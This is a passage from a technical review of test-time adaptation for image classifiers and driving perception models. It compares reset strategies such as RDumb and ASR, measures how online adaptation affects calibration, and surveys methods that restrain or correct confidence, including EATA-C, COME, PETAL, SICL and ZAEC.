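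Hoang and colleagues found that the best interval also varies between datasets. They added resets to RoTTA. On CIFAR-10-C, the error was 31.9% with a reset every 1,000 images, 26.0% with one every 10,000 and 24.8% with one every 150,000. On CIFAR-100-C, the same intervals gave 36.6%, 43.6% and 35.4%. In their main comparison, they reset every 1,000 images and present this as RDumb's setting. RDumb resets every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images, so the comparison probably understates how well periodic resets can work.

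With 64 frames per update and a reset every 1,000 updates, a car processing ten frames a second resets every 64,000 frames, or an hour and 47 minutes. The 200 updates needed to readapt take 21 minutes. If the model updates on every frame, it resets every 100 seconds and takes 20 seconds to readapt. In either case, a scheduled reset could return the car to its source model in the middle of a snowstorm.

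### Choosing when and what to reset

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (March 2026) measured how much badly timed resets hurt accuracy. On the hard level of CCC, about 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and the model then needed an average of 214 batches to recover. The resets that helped raised accuracy by only 4.3 points on average.

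Their alternative, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), looks for predictions that concentrate on a few classes. It averages the logits over a batch, turns the result into probabilities $\hat{p}$ with the softmax, and calculates

$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{p}^{(k)} \log \hat{p}^{(k)}$$

This is the entropy with its sign reversed, so it rises towards zero as one class takes over. ASR compares it with a running average $\bar{C}_{t-1}$ of earlier values and resets part of the network if the new value is higher. The share of layers to reset is

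$$r_t = 0.5 + 20\,(C_t - \bar{C}_{t-1})$$

up to a maximum of 1. If the concentration exceeds its average by 0.01, for example, ASR resets the last 70% of the layers. It starts from the output end because earlier research found that wrong labels damage those layers first. After each reset, the running average starts again from a high value, which prevents another reset straight away.

ASR also adds a penalty similar to EATA's, except that it pulls important parameters towards an average of their earlier adapted values, to recover some of what the reset erased. The pull is stronger when the adapted and source models disagree on more images.

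The table gives the accuracy on CCC with ROID as the underlying method.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with periodic full resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

ASR improved on periodic resets by 44% in relative terms on the hard level, but the model still misclassified almost four in five images. Its resets lowered accuracy nearly as often as RDumb's (38% of the time), but by only 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches. Lim and colleagues also found that EATA with a ResNet-50, which had stayed above the source model in the *RDumb* experiments, fell to 0.8% on the hard level.

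Most of ASR's gain came from its resets. In a smaller set of runs, ROID averaged 33.9% over the three levels without resets, 34.5% with periodic resets, 37.3% with ASR's reset rule alone and 38.3% with the full method. Always resetting the last half of the layers gave 37.9%, so a fixed choice of layers did almost as well as an adjustable one. Timing made a larger difference, as the best fixed interval tested with the rest of ASR in place averaged only 35.9%. That interval was 20,000 batches, 20 times RDumb's.

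The concentration test cannot distinguish a collapsing model from one that is correctly classifying an unusual mix of objects. A car that leaves a town centre for an empty motorway could trigger an unnecessary reset. Lim and colleagues reply that the running average adjusts to a lasting imbalance, and that unnecessary resets do little harm. In one of their tests, lowering the threshold raised accuracy even though it caused more false alarms. Later work on alarms offers other signals that could trigger a reset.

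ASR also works poorly with small batches. Its accuracy on the easy level was only 6.5% with two images per batch, and Lim and colleagues report that all continual methods come close to random guessing with one image per batch. They suggest collecting images until there are enough for an update, which would delay adaptation. ASR also increased the computing time for a batch of 64 images from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds.

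### How much of this comes from driving

None of these reset experiments used driving data. *RDumb*, *The Entropy Enigma* and the studies of PeTTA, ASR and the August stream all tested the classification of individual images, mostly photographs with artificial corruptions.

On street scenes, TENT still declines, but much more slowly. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives TENT's mIoU on Cityscapes-to-ACDC as 56.7 in the first round, 55.9 in the second and 55.0 in the third, while the source model stays at 56.7. Maharana and colleagues list ten-round averages of 54.2 for TENT and 59.3 for CoTTA. These are slightly higher than the averages from Tan and colleagues, but the methods rank in the same order.

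A CCC run is almost 470 times as long as those ten rounds, so the street-scene results cannot rule out a later collapse. They do give one hint that resets might help. CoTTA held steady while EATA eventually declined, and CoTTA's random restoration is the closest thing to a reset in these driving tests.

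## What online adaptation does to calibration: measurements from 2022 on

Most studies of online adaptation report only accuracy. A smaller number, nearly all on image classification, also measured whether the adapted model's confidence matched its accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adaptation changes it by

$$\Delta\text{ECE} = \Delta\text{confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}$$

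If adaptation raises accuracy by 5 percentage points and confidence by 15, ECE rises by 10. Entropy minimization raises confidence directly, whether or not accuracy rises as much. *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Amin and Kim, 2025) named the resulting overconfidence.

### Early measurements

The first results were encouraging because they came from updating normalization statistics alone, without entropy minimization. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recalculated these statistics on each batch of corrupted images, which improved both accuracy and calibration. They explain that corruption pushes a network's internal signals outside their training range, where later layers can give confident but meaningless outputs. The new statistics bring the signals back into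 that range, mostly to regions where the network is uncertain. The method worked less well under more natural shifts and had mixed results with pretrained networks.

*Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that entropy minimization may harm calibration. It compared its method, AdaContrast, with SHOT, which combines pseudo-labels with entropy minimization. AdaContrast takes each image's pseudo-label from the average prediction for images with similar features, and it trains the network to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. On VisDA-C, which has synthetic training images and real test photographs, ECE was 0.65% for AdaContrast and 2.97% for SHOT.

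The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was 8.20% for AdaContrast and 39.16% for SHOT. SHOT's worst bin can hold at most 7.6% of its predictions, because a larger share would push its ECE above 2.97%. The severe overconfidence therefore affected relatively few predictions. AdaContrast had made 15 passes through the test images, so this was a test of offline adaptation. The test also compared only the two adapted models, so it does not show whether either was worse calibrated than the source model.

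### Likelihood and Brier scores during adaptation

*A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (Brahma and Rai, 2022) evaluated the probabilities that models predicted while adapting online, including on the gradually changing version of CIFAR-10-C. The last column of the table is twice the error rate, which is the average Brier score of a model that is completely certain of every answer, since each correct answer scores 0 and each wrong one scores 2.

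| Method | Error | Brier score | Brier score if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 23.9% | 0.408 | 0.479 |
| New statistics only | 13.5% | 0.222 | 0.271 |
| TENT | 29.5% | 0.575 | 0.589 |
| CoTTA | 10.4% | 0.159 | 0.208 |

TENT's score is within 3% of the score for complete certainty. This suggests the adapted model was almost certain of nearly all its answers, including the wrong ones. CoTTA had the best score in the table, partly because it made the fewest errors.

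TENT did even worse on CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity. Its NLL was 7.38 and its Brier score 1.10, compared with 2.49 and 0.67 for the source model. A model that always gave each of the 100 classes a probability of 1% would score 4.61 and 0.99. TENT's probabilities were therefore worse than uniform ones on both measures, although about 39% of its predictions were correct.

On ImageNet-C, however, TENT improved both NLL, from 5.07 to 3.61, and the Brier score, from 0.946 to 0.821. Error also fell, from 82.4% to 66.5%. The higher accuracy may explain the better scores, so they do not show that the model's confidence became more reliable.

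*Variational Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the same average error on CIFAR-10-C with new statistics alone (20.4%) as with TENT (20.1%).

| Method | Error | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics only | 20.4% | 1.00 | 0.335 |
| TENT | 20.1% | 1.94 | 0.371 |
| CoTTA | 16.3% | 0.72 | 0.276 |

An NLL of 1.00 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.37 for the true class, and an NLL of 1.94 to 0.14. TENT therefore gave the true class much less probability, though it made almost the same number of errors. The Brier score rose by only a tenth, probably because its penalty for any one error is at most 2, while NLL has no upper limit. A modest number of extremely confident errors would produce this pattern.

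### ECE on ImageNet-C

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE for several methods on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. One of them, MEMO, makes 64 altered copies of each image, minimizes the entropy of the average prediction, and returns to the source model before the next image. The methods followed different reset rules because TENT collapses without resets.

| Method | Reset to source model | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | Transformer accuracy | Transformer ECE |
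|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | – | 17.9% | 12.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| New statistics only | – | 33.7% | 2.7% | – | – |
| TENT | Before each corruption | 43.1% | 8.5% | 53.9% | 8.8% |
| MEMO | After each image | 23.1% | 19.5% | 45.6% | 35.6% |
| SAR | Never | 44.0% | 10.3% | 58.2% | 9.3% |
| EATA | Never | 48.4% | 14.3% | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| CoTTA | Never | 38.8% | 29.3% | 50.5% | 27.6% |

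With ResNet-50, new statistics almost doubled accuracy and cut calibration error by more than three quarters. Every method in the table that also trained on its own predictions had a higher ECE than new statistics alone, even though most were more accurate.

TENT had an ECE of 8.5%, compared with 12.6% for the source model, but the improvement came from recalculating the normalization statistics. Adding entropy minimization to that step raised ECE by almost six points. The vision transformer shows the effect of entropy minimization alone, because it uses layer normalization and TENT has no statistics to recalculate. There, entropy minimization raised ECE from 7.5% to 8.8% while raising accuracy by 14 points.

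TENT did the most harm to calibration on images that were hard to classify. Compared with new statistics alone, TENT raised ResNet-50's accuracy on images with reduced contrast from 18.1% to 30.0%, but also raised ECE from 7.6% to 21.9%. In fog, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.7% and ECE fell from 5.4% to 3.4%, which may have been because new statistics had left the model slightly underconfident and TENT raised its confidence.

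A model can become overconfident even when errors don't accumulate. MEMO returns to the source model after every image, so an error on one image cannot affect the next. It still raised the transformer's ECE from 7.5% to 35.6%, while improving accuracy by six points.

The different reset rules make the averages hard to compare, but every method started from the source model on Gaussian noise, the first corruption. On that corruption, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 3.6% with CoTTA, 3.7% with SAR, 10.5% with EATA and 11.7% with TENT. Tan and colleagues conclude from the EATA and TENT figures that EATA's filtering improves calibration. Over all 15 corruptions, EATA's average ECE was higher than TENT's, although TENT had the advantage of being reset before each one.

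### CoTTA became overconfident before it lost accuracy

CoTTA's ECE rose sharply after the first corruption. The table shows accuracy followed by ECE for ResNet-50.

| Corruption | Source model | New statistics only | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (1st) | 1.8%, 16.6% | 15.8%, 1.1% | 19.9%, 3.6% |
| Shot noise (2nd) | 3.0%, 16.1% | 16.7%, 0.8% | 31.8%, 17.4% |
| Glass blur (5th) | 10.1%, 10.7% | 19.3%, 1.3% | 34.4%, 30.4% |
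| Frost (9th) | 22.1%, 12.9% | 35.0%, 1.0% | 38.6%, 34.2% |
| Brightness (11th) | 58.7%, 2.3% | 65.9%, 1.4% | 51.8%, 33.1% |
| JPEG compression (15th) | 37.5%, 6.0% | 42.0%, 4.8% | 43.1%, 35.9% |

On the compressed images, CoTTA was right 43% of the time. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 79%.

The rise in ECE from 3.6% to 35.9% compares images with different corruptions. But the compressed images themselves do not explain CoTTA's high ECE, because the source model's ECE on them was only 6.0%, or 4.8% with new statistics.

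CoTTA was more accurate than new statistics alone on each of the first nine corruptions and first fell behind on the tenth, fog. However, its ECE had already passed 30% by the fifth. An engineer who had labels but tracked only accuracy would have thought the adaptation was working until fog. Results on the transformer were similar, with CoTTA's ECE rising from 9.0% on the first corruption to 31.8% on the last.

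The cause of this overconfidence is unclear. CoTTA trains the student on the teacher's soft labels, and the loss is lowest when the student's confidence matches the teacher's, so the loss does not directly push the student's confidence higher. The settings may have contributed, because CoTTA apparently never averaged its predictions over altered images in these experiments. That averaging would usually have made its labels less confident.

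CoTTA also looks better on ImageNet-C in Brahma and Rai's results. Its NLL was 3.34, against 4.00 for new statistics alone, and its Brier score was 0.768, against 0.835. CoTTA also made fewer errors, so these scores could improve even if its confidence was too high. Telling whether the two studies disagree would require ECE from the same runs.

### Overconfidence under a constant corruption

In the experiments so far, the conditions kept changing while the model adapted. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran TENT on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise only. Calibration error rose steadily during adaptation and had tripled by the end. Changing conditions cannot explain this rise, because the noise stayed the same.

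Tan and colleagues found something similar with a vision transformer. They adapted it to 80% of the ImageNet images with Gaussian noise and tested it on the rest. Once TENT had converged, the model's accuracy and calibration quickly got worse.

The CIFAR-10-C result is more surprising, because in the *RDumb* experiments TENT's accuracy did not collapse even after 100 million shuffled images from that dataset. Together, the two studies suggest that confidence can diverge from accuracy even when accuracy does not collapse, although no single experiment tracked both over such a long run.

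Nam and colleagues also examined a model that did not adapt as the corruption type changed. Its ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the reliability diagrams looked very different. Overconfidence and underconfidence can produce the same ECE, as this invented example shows.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Predictions above a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
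| Model A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | All |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | None |

Model A needs a temperature above 1, and model B needs a temperature below 1. If a vehicle's perception model changed from one state to the other during a drive, a monitor that tracked only ECE would show no change. After the change, a correction fitted at the start of the drive would make calibration worse.

### More confidence in the same answers

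Accuracy and confidence usually change together during adaptation, so their effects on calibration are hard to separate. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of confidence by examining only images whose predicted class did not change during adaptation. The tests used CLIP, a vision-language model, on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

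The tested methods adapt CLIP in different ways. TPT adjusts the text that describes the classes, and TPS shifts the features that represent each class. TDA stores features from earlier test images and compares new images with them. DPE updates both the image features and the text features that represent each class.

| Method | Images with unchanged answers | Change in confidence on these images | Change in ECE on these images |
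|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9% | +12.9 points | +10.5 points |
| TPS | 65.9% | +29.7 points | +20.3 points |
| TDA | 89.9% | +8.8 points | +8.6 points |
| DPE | 61.2% | +29.5 points | +19.2 points |

Accuracy on these images could not change, so ECE rose only because confidence changed. With TPS and DPE, ECE rose by about ten points less than confidence did. The original model was probably underconfident on some of these images, so part of the increase in confidence corrected that.

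Lowering the temperature has the same effect. In the softmax example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the road pixel's confidence from 0.84 to 0.98, and the predicted class would still be road. A planner with a threshold of 0.9 would reject the pixel at 0.84 but accept it at 0.98. The mIoU would stay the same, as would a detector's average precision if all its scores rose without changing order.

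On all images in four ImageNet variants, CLIP had an average accuracy of 57.2% and an ECE of 5.0%. Adaptation raised accuracy to between 58.5% and 64.1%, depending on the method, and ECE to between 10.9% and 28.5%. In the full comparison of five methods on 15 datasets, ECE rose in 62 of the 75 combinations.

Jiang and colleagues also found that ECE tended to rise most where adaptation had reduced entropy most, but they found no consistent relationship among predictions whose entropy had not fallen. Adaptation can also worsen calibration without minimizing an entropy loss. TDA changes none of CLIP's weights, yet it raised average ECE on the ImageNet variants from 5.0% to 10.9%.

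### When more confidence is an improvement

Caltech101, a set of object photographs, is the clearest counterexample in the same study. CLIP was right on 93.3% of the images but underconfident. DPE raised both accuracy, to 95.7%, and confidence, which lowered ECE from 5.07% to 1.69%. Restoring the original level of uncertainty would have undone this improvement.

A badly overconfident source model can also become better calibrated if adaptation raises accuracy enough. Tan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other depictions of ImageNet objects. Each method started from the source model and adapted to this dataset alone. The table gives the ECE.

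| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17.7% | 5.0% |
| New statistics only | 13.4% | – |
| TENT | 17.8% | 7.4% |
| MEMO | 26.9% | 32.1% |
| CoTTA | 15.8% | 7.4% |
| SAR | 14.6% | 5.2% |
| EATA | 16.7% | 5.8% |

With ResNet-50, TENT raised accuracy by 4.3 points and left ECE almost unchanged, so confidence probably rose by about as much as accuracy. CoTTA, SAR and EATA lowered ECE slightly. The transformer was much better calibrated before adaptation, and all five methods that trained on their own predictions worsened its calibration.

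The length of adaptation also seems to matter. With ResNet-50, CoTTA's ECE was 15.8% on ImageNet-R, in a run of 30,000 images, and 29.3% on ImageNet-C, in a run of 750,000. But the datasets differ in other ways, and CoTTA's ECE on ImageNet-C had already reached 17.4% on the second corruption.

### The missing measurements for driving

There seem to be no published ECE, NLL or Brier scores for models that adapt online on ACDC, SHIFT, KITTI or nuScenes. The results for these datasets are mostly accuracy scores. Deshmukh and colleagues write that researchers studying detection under changed conditions rarely make calibration an explicit goal, even though pseudo-label selection and deployment decisions depend on confidence.

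Recent work still evaluates adaptation by accuracy. *CD-Buffer* (2026) tests a camera detector over ten rounds of changing fog density on KITTI and reports average precision. *FIND* (2026) also uses average precision, for lidar detectors under eight types of corruption. It reports a gain of 11 points over the unadapted source model when some laser echoes were incomplete, but it notes that adapted detectors sometimes do worse than the source model.

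Researchers could fill this gap without new labels. They could calculate ECE from the labels they use for mIoU if they saved the model's confidence for each pixel. For detectors, they would also have to choose the overlap at which a box counts as correct.

The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' study of 3D camera detectors. As they added stronger noise to KITTI images, the source model became less certain of both object classes and distances. This drop in certainty is useful because the planner can treat it as a sign that conditions have become harder. Entropy minimization counteracts the drop by raising scores that are already high. This fits the pattern from image classification, but a higher score is a calibration error only if the detection is not correspondingly more likely to be right.

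Overconfidence is likely in street scenes as well, because the entropy gradient is the same for a pixel as for a whole image. Over ten rounds on Cityscapes-to-ACDC, TENT trained the model towards more confident predictions while its mIoU fell, so the gap between confidence and accuracy probably widened. But the fall in mIoU could come mostly from rare classes, with a much smaller drop in the share of correct pixels.

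The benefit of new statistics is less likely to carry over to driving. Nado and colleagues used batches of 100 or 500 images in their main image tests, far more than a segmentation model usually processes at once. New statistics alone also lowered accuracy on ACDC and on rainy KITTI frames in driving order, and calibration could easily have worsened too.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, offline self-training improved calibration on street scenes, but it used labelled source images, which a vehicle usually lacks. The prediction that online adaptation makes driving models overconfident is therefore inferred from image classification, and the size of the effect on the road is unknown.

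## Methods that restrain or correct confidence, from 2023

Entropy minimization raises a model's confidence whether or not its accuracy improves. Some researchers have therefore changed the training objective. Others limit how far each weight moves by using a probability distribution over the weights, or correct the confidence scores only after adaptation. Almost all the evidence comes from image classification.

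### EATA-C: agreement instead of entropy

A model can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge that it could still acquire, or because the image is too degraded for a confident answer. Tan and colleagues argue that adaptation should reduce uncertainty only where knowledge is missing, while entropy minimization reduces it everywhere. Their method EATA-C looks for missing knowledge by running each input through the full network and through a thinned copy that randomly skips some layers. If $\hat{y}$ are the full network's probabilities and $\hat{y}_{\text{sub}}$ those of the thinned copy, the main loss is

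$$\mathcal{L}_c = D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y}_{\text{sub}},\, \hat{y}_{\text{fuse}}), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{fuse}} = \frac{\hat{y} + (1-p)\,\hat{y}_{\text{sub}}}{2-p}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only if they are equal. Matching the full network exactly would be too hard for the thinned copy, so the constant $p$ sets how far the target lies from the copy's own output.

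Suppose the full network gives a sidewalk pixel a road probability of 0.60 and the thinned copy gives 0.50. With $p = 0.2$, the target is (0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50) / 1.8 = 0.556, and training moves the thinned copy towards it. Once both give 0.60, the loss is zero and no longer changes the probabilities, whereas entropy minimization would keep raising them towards 1.00. Because the two networks share weights, the full network's probability may still change during training, but this loss does not require it to rise.

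A second term adjusts the thinned copy's entropy $H_{\text{sub}}$ according to whether the two networks predict the same class:

$$\mathcal{L} = S(x)\big[\mathcal{L}_c + \alpha\, C(x)\, H_{\text{sub}}(x)\big] + \beta \sum_i \omega_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$$

If they agree, $C(x)$ is 1 and training lowers the entropy. If they disagree, $C(x)$ is −1 and training raises it, because disagreement suggests that the image lies near a boundary between classes. The filters $S(x)$ and the weight penalty come from EATA, but here every input that passes the filters counts equally.

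Tan and colleagues tested the parts on a vision transformer with the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, restarting from the source model before each one.

| Training objective | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| TENT | 53.9% | 8.8% |
| Entropy term only | 53.4% | 4.1% |
| Agreement loss only | 65.6% | 3.3% |
| Both | 65.9% | 2.5% |
| Both, with weight penalty | 66.4% | 2.6% |
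| Both, with weight penalty and filters (EATA-C) | 65.9% | 3.3% |

The entropy term had about the same accuracy as TENT but less than half its calibration error. The agreement loss accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. The filters reduced the number of images that caused an update from 50,000 to about 32,400 per corruption but slightly raised ECE.

In a continuous run through all 15 corruptions with ResNet-50, EATA-C had a mean ECE of 5.7%, compared with 14.3% for EATA, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 49.5% compared with 48.4%. Updating only the normalization statistics gave a lower ECE than EATA-C but much lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 source model with random layer skipping, so EATA-C's thinned copy of the model may work less well in a network trained without it.

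Restarting the model also improves calibration. The next table gives the mean ECE with and without a restart before each corruption.

| Method | ResNet-50, continuous | ResNet-50, restarted | Transformer, continuous | Transformer, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 29.3% | 5.0% | 27.6% | 8.4% |
| EATA | 14.3% | 8.1% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| SAR | 10.3% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| EATA-C | 5.7% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

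CoTTA's severe overconfidence therefore built up over the long run and did not come from any single corruption. With restarts, SAR was better calibrated than EATA-C on ResNet-50, though less accurate (44.4% against 49.0%). EATA-C's main advantage is that it stays fairly well calibrated without restarts. With a stricter entropy filter, it adapted the transformer to 50,000 images in 402 seconds, faster than TENT (518 seconds) but slower than EATA (346 seconds).

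### COME: an entropy that includes "I do not know"

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, keep entropy minimization but give the model another option besides the known classes. Their method treats the exponential of each logit as evidence. With $S = \sum_k \exp(z^{(k)})$, it calculates a belief $b_k$ for each class and an overall uncertainty $u$:

$$b_k = \frac{\exp(z^{(k)}) - 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k + u = 1$$

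The loss is the entropy of the $K$ beliefs $b_k$ and the uncertainty $u$, $-\sum_k b_k \log b_k - u \log u$. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the beliefs are 0.83, 0.10 and 0.03, and the uncertainty is 0.05. Halving the logits raises the uncertainty to 0.26, because smaller logits count as weaker evidence.

Although the model could lower this entropy by moving all the mass to $u$, a trained network usually starts with one belief far above $u$, and training then strengthens that belief. COME is therefore also designed to keep $u$ close to the source model's value, which it does indirectly by removing the part of each gradient that would lengthen the logit vector.

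This constraint matters more than the new entropy. In an ablation with TENT on ImageNet-C, the new entropy alone barely changed accuracy (52.8% to 52.7%), while the constraint with ordinary entropy raised it to 60.9%. Using both raised it only slightly further, to 61.2%, but accuracy on the worst corruption rose from 25.5% to 51.7%. COME took 130 seconds for 50,000 images, one second more than TENT.

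Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on confidence:

$$\max_k p^{(k)} \le \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\big(-K/(u_0 - \delta)\big)}$$

where $u_0$ is the source model's uncertainty and $\delta$ the change allowed. This limit is too loose to restrain anything. Their proof assumes positive logits, so $u_0$ cannot exceed 1, and with the 19 classes of Cityscapes the limit is always above 0.999999. The definitions give a tighter one. Each probability equals $b_k + u/K$, so confidence cannot exceed $1 - u(K-1)/K$. With 19 classes and an uncertainty of 0.10, that is 0.905.

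Even this limit only helps if $u$ stays fixed, which a fixed logit length does not ensure. The logits (4, 2, 1) and (4.58, 0, 0) both have a length of 4.58, but the first set gives a confidence of 0.84 and the second gives 0.98. The uncertainty also depends on a constant that does not affect the softmax. For example, adding 3 to each of the logits (4, 2, 1) lowers $u$ from 0.05 to 0.002. Kirscher and colleagues found that this constant varies from place to place in real segmentation outputs, so $u$ may be a poor measure of uncertainty on street scenes.

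### Softer labels for unfamiliar inputs

Amin and Kim's certainty regularizer also uses the length of the logit vector, but uses it with the network's entropy to adjust the confidence of each pseudo-label. An unfamiliar image often produces high entropy and a short logit vector, and training should then use a softer label.

The gradient $p - y$ is zero when the prediction matches the label, so if the label gives road a probability of 0.70, training raises the road probability only until it reaches 0.70. The confidence penalty of Zou and colleagues also limited confidence, but to about 91% for every pixel, whereas this limit varies between inputs. Amin and Kim report lower ECE and NLL than rival methods at similar accuracy. However, if a wrong prediction has low entropy and large logits, both measures classify the input as familiar and its label stays sharp.

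### PETAL: uncertainty about the weights

PETAL, the method that Brahma and Rai introduced in their work on lifelong adaptation, starts from the idea that the source data do not determine every weight equally well. During source training, it records how much each weight varies and fits a normal distribution with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. At test time, the student's loss combines this distribution, $q(\theta)$, with the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's predictions:

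$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log q(\theta) + \lambda\, \text{CE}(\text{teacher}, \text{student}), \qquad -\log q(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{(\theta_i - m_i)^2}{2 s_i^2} + \text{constant}$$

Moving a weight by 0.02 adds 2 to the loss if its standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.02 if its standard deviation is 0.1. This resembles EATA's penalty, except that a weight's importance comes from its variation during source training.

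PETAL also replaces CoTTA's random restoration of weights with a targeted one. It computes the squared gradient of the cross-entropy for each weight and resets the weights with the smallest squared gradients to their values in the source model. These weights matter least for the current inputs, so resetting them should remove drift without erasing what the model has just learned.

Although the method is probabilistic, it adapts a single set of weights and uses the distribution to limit how far they move. It does not average predictions over many plausible sets of weights, although doing so would lower confidence wherever those sets disagree. Lyu and colleagues instead turn the source model into a network with a distribution for every weight before deployment, and they keep updating these distributions during adaptation. They also question whether the source model should be the only reference,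 and use a mixture of it and the teacher. Both methods need extra preparation on source data.

PETAL's NLL and Brier score on ImageNet-C were only slightly better than CoTTA's, which is weak evidence of better calibration.

### Why one temperature cannot follow the model

Temperature scaling could correct the confidence without changing the adaptation, but the right temperature depends on the model's current state. Suppose a two-class model gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90 and is right 70% of the time. A temperature of 2.6 lowers the confidence to 0.70. If further adaptation raises the original confidence to 0.98 without improving accuracy, the same temperature gives 0.82, and the correct temperature is 4.6. If a new condition instead lowers the original confidence to 0.75 and accuracy stays at 70%, a temperature of 2.6 gives 0.60, which is too low.

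Nam and colleagues therefore estimate confidence separately for each input. Their method SICL, short for "style invariance as a correctness likelihood", checks whether the predicted class survives changes of style, such as brightness or contrast, that leave the objects in the image unchanged. For each channel of an early layer's signal $f$, it replaces the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ with randomly altered values $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$:

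$$f' = \sigma'\,\frac{f - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

The rest of the network then makes a prediction from $f'$. SICL repeats this 20 times and records the share $\gamma_{\text{style}}$ of predictions that match the original one. It also makes 20 versions with noise in the content, $(f-\mu)/\sigma$, and records the share $\gamma_{\text{content}}$ that still match. The corrected confidence is

$$(1 - \gamma_{\text{content}})\;\gamma_{\text{style}}$$

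If 18 of 20 restyled versions and 4 of 20 distorted ones keep the class, the confidence is (1 − 4/20) × 18/20 = 0.72. If the model has collapsed completely and predicts road for any input, both shares are 1, so the content factor (1 minus the distorted share) and the corrected confidence are zero.

The table gives the average ECE over several networks and adaptation methods on streams with changing corruptions.

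| Correction | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted on source data | 18.3% | 44.4% | 15.4% |
| Average of runs with dropout | 15.9% | 12.4% | 14.9% |
| PseudoCal | 15.4% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| SICL | 7.1% | 5.5% | 8.4% |

SICL had the lowest ECE of the corrections compared in 63 of 72 combinations, including those with single-corruption streams. The comparison does not list the uncorrected models, so it does not show how much SICL improves on them. Nam and colleagues calculate ECE within each batch and average the results, which makes their figures hard to compare with those of other studies.

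SICL needs no labels, source data or gradients, but using 20 versions of each type requires 40 extra runs through most of the network. Five restyled versions were enough to bring ECE below 10% on CIFAR-100-C. SICL also returns only one number per prediction rather than a full set of class probabilities.

### The unadapted model as a reference

In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction for vision-language models called ZAEC (zero-shot-anchored entropy calibration). It runs the unadapted model alongside the adapted one and compares their entropies for each image. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, ZAEC chooses the smallest temperature that restores it:

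$$T_i = \min\left\{T \ge 1 : H\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(z_i^{\text{adapted}}/T\right)\right) = H\!\left(p_i^{\text{unadapted}}\right)\right\}$$

Otherwise, ZAEC leaves the prediction unchanged. If the unadapted logits are 4, 2 and 1 and adaptation doubles them, the confidence rises from 0.84 to 0.98. ZAEC then finds a temperature of 2, which returns the confidence to 0.84. As with any temperature scaling, accuracy stays the same.

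The next table gives the average ECE of CLIP on four ImageNet variants. Without adaptation it was 5.0%.

| Adaptation method | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted on source data | ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 12.1% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| TPS | 28.5% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| TDA | 10.9% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| DPE | 22.4% | 10.8% | 6.7% |

Correcting only the predictions whose entropy had risen brought almost no benefit, which supports Jiang and colleagues' decision not to correct them. The method's weakness is that it assumes the unadapted model had the right level of uncertainty. On Caltech101, where CLIP starts out underconfident, DPE lowered the ECE to 1.7%, but ZAEC then raised it to 5.4%.

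Restored entropy can also be misleading when adaptation changes the answer. Suppose there are only two classes, and the unadapted model gives road 0.60 and sidewalk 0.40, while the adapted one gives sidewalk 0.95. ZAEC lowers the confidence in sidewalk to 0.60, the same confidence the unadapted model had in road, even if there was good evidence for the change.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, go further and never update the source model. (This is a different group from the one behind COME.) Their September 2026 method, GAIN, keeps running averages of the network's internal features for each class, using its own predictions to assign images to classes. For a new image, it derives class probabilities $q$ from the distances to these averages and combines them with the source model's probabilities $s$:

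$$p^{(k)} \propto \big(s^{(k)}\big)^{1-\lambda}\big(q^{(k)}\big)^{\lambda}$$

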